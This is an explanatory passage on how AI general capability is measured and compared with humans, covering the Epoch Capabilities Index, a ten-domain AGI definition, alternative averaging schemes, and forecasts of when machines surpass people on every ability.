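Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, and another solves half of the tasks at every level. Their averages are equal, but the first gets twice the generality score of the second. But a system that solves everything up to 1 and nothing harder gets eight times the score of one that solves everything up to 4, so the formula is only useful for comparing systems with similar averages.

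### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few AI models take all the same tests, and old tests become too easy for new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with both problems by putting models and tests on one scale. In June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which adapts a technique that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

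Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits all the available results as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

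By September 2026 the highest value was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. To see what the rise from 150 means, consider two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Index value | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the newer model 11% more capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modeling assumptions also determine the size of a step and going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as from 85 to 100.

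A more serious limitation for the question of dominance is that the formula gives each model only one capability, *C*, and all the slopes are positive. A model with a higher *C* therefore has a higher expected score on every benchmark, and the formula treats any exception as noise. If the four metrics in the earlier example were benchmarks with equal difficulties and slopes, the index would put A above B and treat A's score of 20 as an unusually bad result. So a value of 167 is good evidence of progress across the benchmarks as a group, but it can't show that the model has no weak points.

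### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, keep the abilities separate before adding them up. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from the psychological theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and each contributes up to 10% to the total:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
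|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each domain contributes at most 10% of the score, so even a model that far surpasses people at mathematics needs full marks in the other nine domains to reach 100%. A score of 100% would mean that the model at least matches the chosen standard in all ten domains, but it would not show that the model beats people in any of them.

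A total below 100% is ambiguous because a model with 90% could be slightly weak everywhere or completely unable to form new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues give the second case as an example, compare it to amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the profile to two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither.

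Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of means that includes the earlier ones:

*M*_*p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*_*n*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for the arithmetic mean) to 24%.

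These results depend heavily on what number replaces a score of zero. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with about a millionth of full marks. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, and its overall result from 24% to about 36%. No memory test can distinguish a score of one millionth from zero, so the choice has no basis in evidence. The measure also still ranks machine A, at about 61, above machine B, at 60.

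Hendrycks and Fourati disagree less than these numbers suggest. Every mean in the family equals 100 when all the scores are 100, and is lower otherwise. Both methods therefore have the same threshold for AGI, and differ only in how far below it a given model scores.

Another dispute is over workarounds. A model that can't store memories can reread long records of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they hide real weaknesses, since rereading takes too much computation when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. But if a workaround lets a machine do better than people on a memory test, the machine has still beaten them on that metric. Their objection is strongest against short tests, where rereading works well enough to hide the weakness.

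*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain score with fixing its domains in advance, so a system can't pass on a favorable subset. It also finds that the definition doesn't settle whether doing a task when prompted is enough. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is for a model more than a year old.

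### Measuring how fast a machine learns

Goldfeder and colleagues reject checklists altogether because the number of possible skills is practically unlimited. They would instead measure how quickly a system learns new skills. This has a clear advantage over a checklist, since developers can't prepare a model for tasks that nobody has chosen yet. It also emphasizes learning from experience, which is close to the domain where GPT-5 scored zero.

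But a tester still has to choose tasks and combine the results. Suppose a person needs 200 hours to learn each of ten tasks. One machine learns nine of them in an hour each and the tenth in 1,000 hours, while another needs 110 hours for each. The first has the lower average, 100.9 hours, but only the second learns every task faster than the person.

Testers would also need to account for what a system already knows. A model that has read thousands of chess books may seem to learn a chess variant quickly. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence is closest to that of Goldfeder and colleagues, includes prior knowledge and experience in his calculation. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human abilities only if they have "utility", but don't say whether that means economic value, social agreement or something else. Two testers with different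 ideas of utility could rank the same machines differently.

### Comparing models with groups of people

None of these measures compares a model with the range of human ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to make that comparison using nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts.

A single scale doesn't work well for this purpose. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The lab therefore gave each model and each group of people four abilities. A benchmark draws on each ability to a different degree, and the weighted sum of the abilities, compared with the benchmark's difficulty, determines the expected score. These were the results in late August 2026:

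| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as programming projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

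On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. The lab cautions that such results reflect broad recall more than the ability to do research.

The comparison had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions the calculation gave different answers each time. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as average people at every ability. That may be roughly true of these four abilities, but it means the lab assumed dominance among the groups of people instead of finding it. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

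The weighted sum also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, like the earlier task that needed both recall and planning, but the calculation did not converge.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one right way to combine scores. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, from February 2026, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list them or decide how much each counts. Someone could build a formula that gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, they write, but another formula, about equally plausible, would give a very different result.

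In the four-metric example, the ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the fourth metric has weight *w* and the other three share the rest equally, machine A's weighted average is 90 − 70*w*. A beats B if *w* is below 43% and beats the person if *w* is below 57%. Someone who thinks the fourth metric is almost all that matters will call A less intelligent than the person, while someone who thinks it barely matters will call A far more intelligent.

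But B has a higher average than the person under any weights, as does any machine that scores higher on every metric. Conversely, a machine that has the higher average under all weights must score higher on every metric, because all the weight could be put on any one of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore undermines most claims that one mind is smarter than another, but not a claim of dominance on an agreed list of metrics, though people can still disagree about what belongs on the list.

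In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the tasks and how often each comes up, and a tiny change in that mix can change the answer. In the simplest case, a definition requires success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly that. If the tasks it fails become slightly more common, it no longer qualifies.

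Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. They expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. This is close to Kelly's prediction, but a different architecture is only a reason to expect a different profile of abilities. As with Togelius's vectors, a machine's profile could differ from the human one and still be higher on every metric.

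Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more convincing about what individual tests can prove. Researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways people can't see, and some critics concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody takes this to show that people lack general intelligence.

A strange mistake doesn't by itself rule out dominance. If a program mislabels one ordinary photograph in 1,000 and people mislabel five, the program is better at the task, however silly its mistake looks. But if people reliably do better at labeling the altered photographs, the program doesn't dominate them on any list of metrics that includes that task.

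High scores are also weaker evidence of general capability than they seem. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that any evidence linking these tests to broader abilities comes only from studies of humans. Testing more abilities helps, but slowly. A machine that beats people on 100 metrics chosen at random could still lose on about 3% of the full list, or 30 metrics out of 1,000, because a machine with that many losses would pass such a test about one time in twenty.

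Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks defend a much more lenient standard in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They answer yes, and argue that general intelligence doesn't require success at everything. This fits how we talk about people, since nobody can do everything and we don't usually conclude that nobody has general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues would conclude that nobody has it. They also argue that language ability isn't enough, and cite Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

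If Chen and his co-authors are right, AGI already exists. That would not refute Kelly's prediction, which is about a machine that beats people at everything.

### When the last ability arrives

The choice of definition has a large effect on forecasts. If AGI requires every ability on a list, then its date is the date of the last one. Suppose there are 100 abilities, and machines overtake people on each at a date that averages 2030 with a standard deviation of five years. With normally distributed dates and the same correlation *r* between every pair, as in the earlier model of a machine's scores, the expected date of the last is

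2030 + 5 × √(1 − *r*) × 2.51,

where 2.51 is the average value of the largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A definition that requires only some of the abilities gives an earlier date:

| Abilities required | Independent | Correlation of 0.8 | Perfect coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 50 of the 100 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Any 90 of the 100 | 2036 | 2033 | 2030 |
| All 100 | 2042 or 2043 | 2035 or 2036 | 2030 |

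Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date for every ability and still give AGI dates 12 years apart, because one requires half the abilities and the other requires all of them. They could also be 12 years apart when both require all the abilities, because one thinks the dates are independent and the other thinks they are perfectly coupled.

Coupling makes the expected last date earlier but less certain. The standard deviation of that date is five years under perfect coupling, because everything could come early or late together, and about two years under independence.

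The calculation assumes that no ability is far behind the others. If machines were unlikely to match people at some physical skill before 2060, the date would depend almost entirely on that skill. The calculation also assumes that a machine keeps its old abilities as it gains new ones. If abilities trade off, different machines might beat people at each of the 100 by 2043 without any one machine beating them at all 100. The latest of the separate dates would then be only the earliest possible date for dominance.

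*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* contains forecasts for several human standards based on the same data. It extends the recent trend of the best models in a straight line:

| Standard | Fluid intelligence | Agentic capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalist | About reached | Summer 2026 |
| Domain expert | Spring 2027 | By mid-2027 |
| Committee of domain experts | – | Mid-2027 |
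| Top performer | Mid-2028 | – |

Models had probably already passed every group on scientific knowledge. They would match skilled generalists on all three abilities around summer 2026, but would not pass top performers on fluid intelligence alone until mid-2028. These dates come from the six runs that agreed with one another, and the 95% ranges extend several years later. The forecast also tracks the best model on each ability separately. These could be different models, so even if the records passed every group, one machine might not have all the abilities.

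Published forecasts from different groups are harder to compare because they usually differ in more than their definitions. The groups may have asked different people, in different months, or disagreed about whether to count a machine that can do a task only at enormous cost. Some questions also assume that AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, a 30% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. The forecaster's median date is 2050. If the question assumes arrival by 2100, the median moves to the earlier date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance, which is half of the 80% chance of arrival by 2100.

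In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues forecast only a year ahead. They thought a score of 100% was unlikely in that time, partly because models still made up facts and couldn't keep learning from experience.

### Large effects before dominance

We can't infer much about when AI will start to change the world from a forecast of when it will gain the last ability. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can design a pandemic virus and one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. A machine could do either without being able to judge music or remember last week's conversation. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about benefits, arguing that AI can be very useful without being general because people already are.

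People can also make up for a machine's weaknesses. If machine A works with the person from the earlier example and each does what they are better at, the pair scores (90, 90, 90, 50), which is far ahead of machine B on three metrics and ten points behind on the fourth, even though A alone doesn't dominate anyone.

Missing abilities still limit how much a machine can speed up a project. Suppose a machine does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, who do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about nine times as fast. If the machine could also do the last 10% at the same rate, the project would go 100 times as fast.

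The last few abilities can therefore matter a great deal when a job requires all of them. One item on the Hendrycks list is an AI that does all AI research and development without people, which could lead to very rapid progress. It would need every ability that research requires, including the ones machines are worst at. But it wouldn't need to beat people at smelling smoke or telling jokes, so it could arrive long before a machine that meets Kelly's test.
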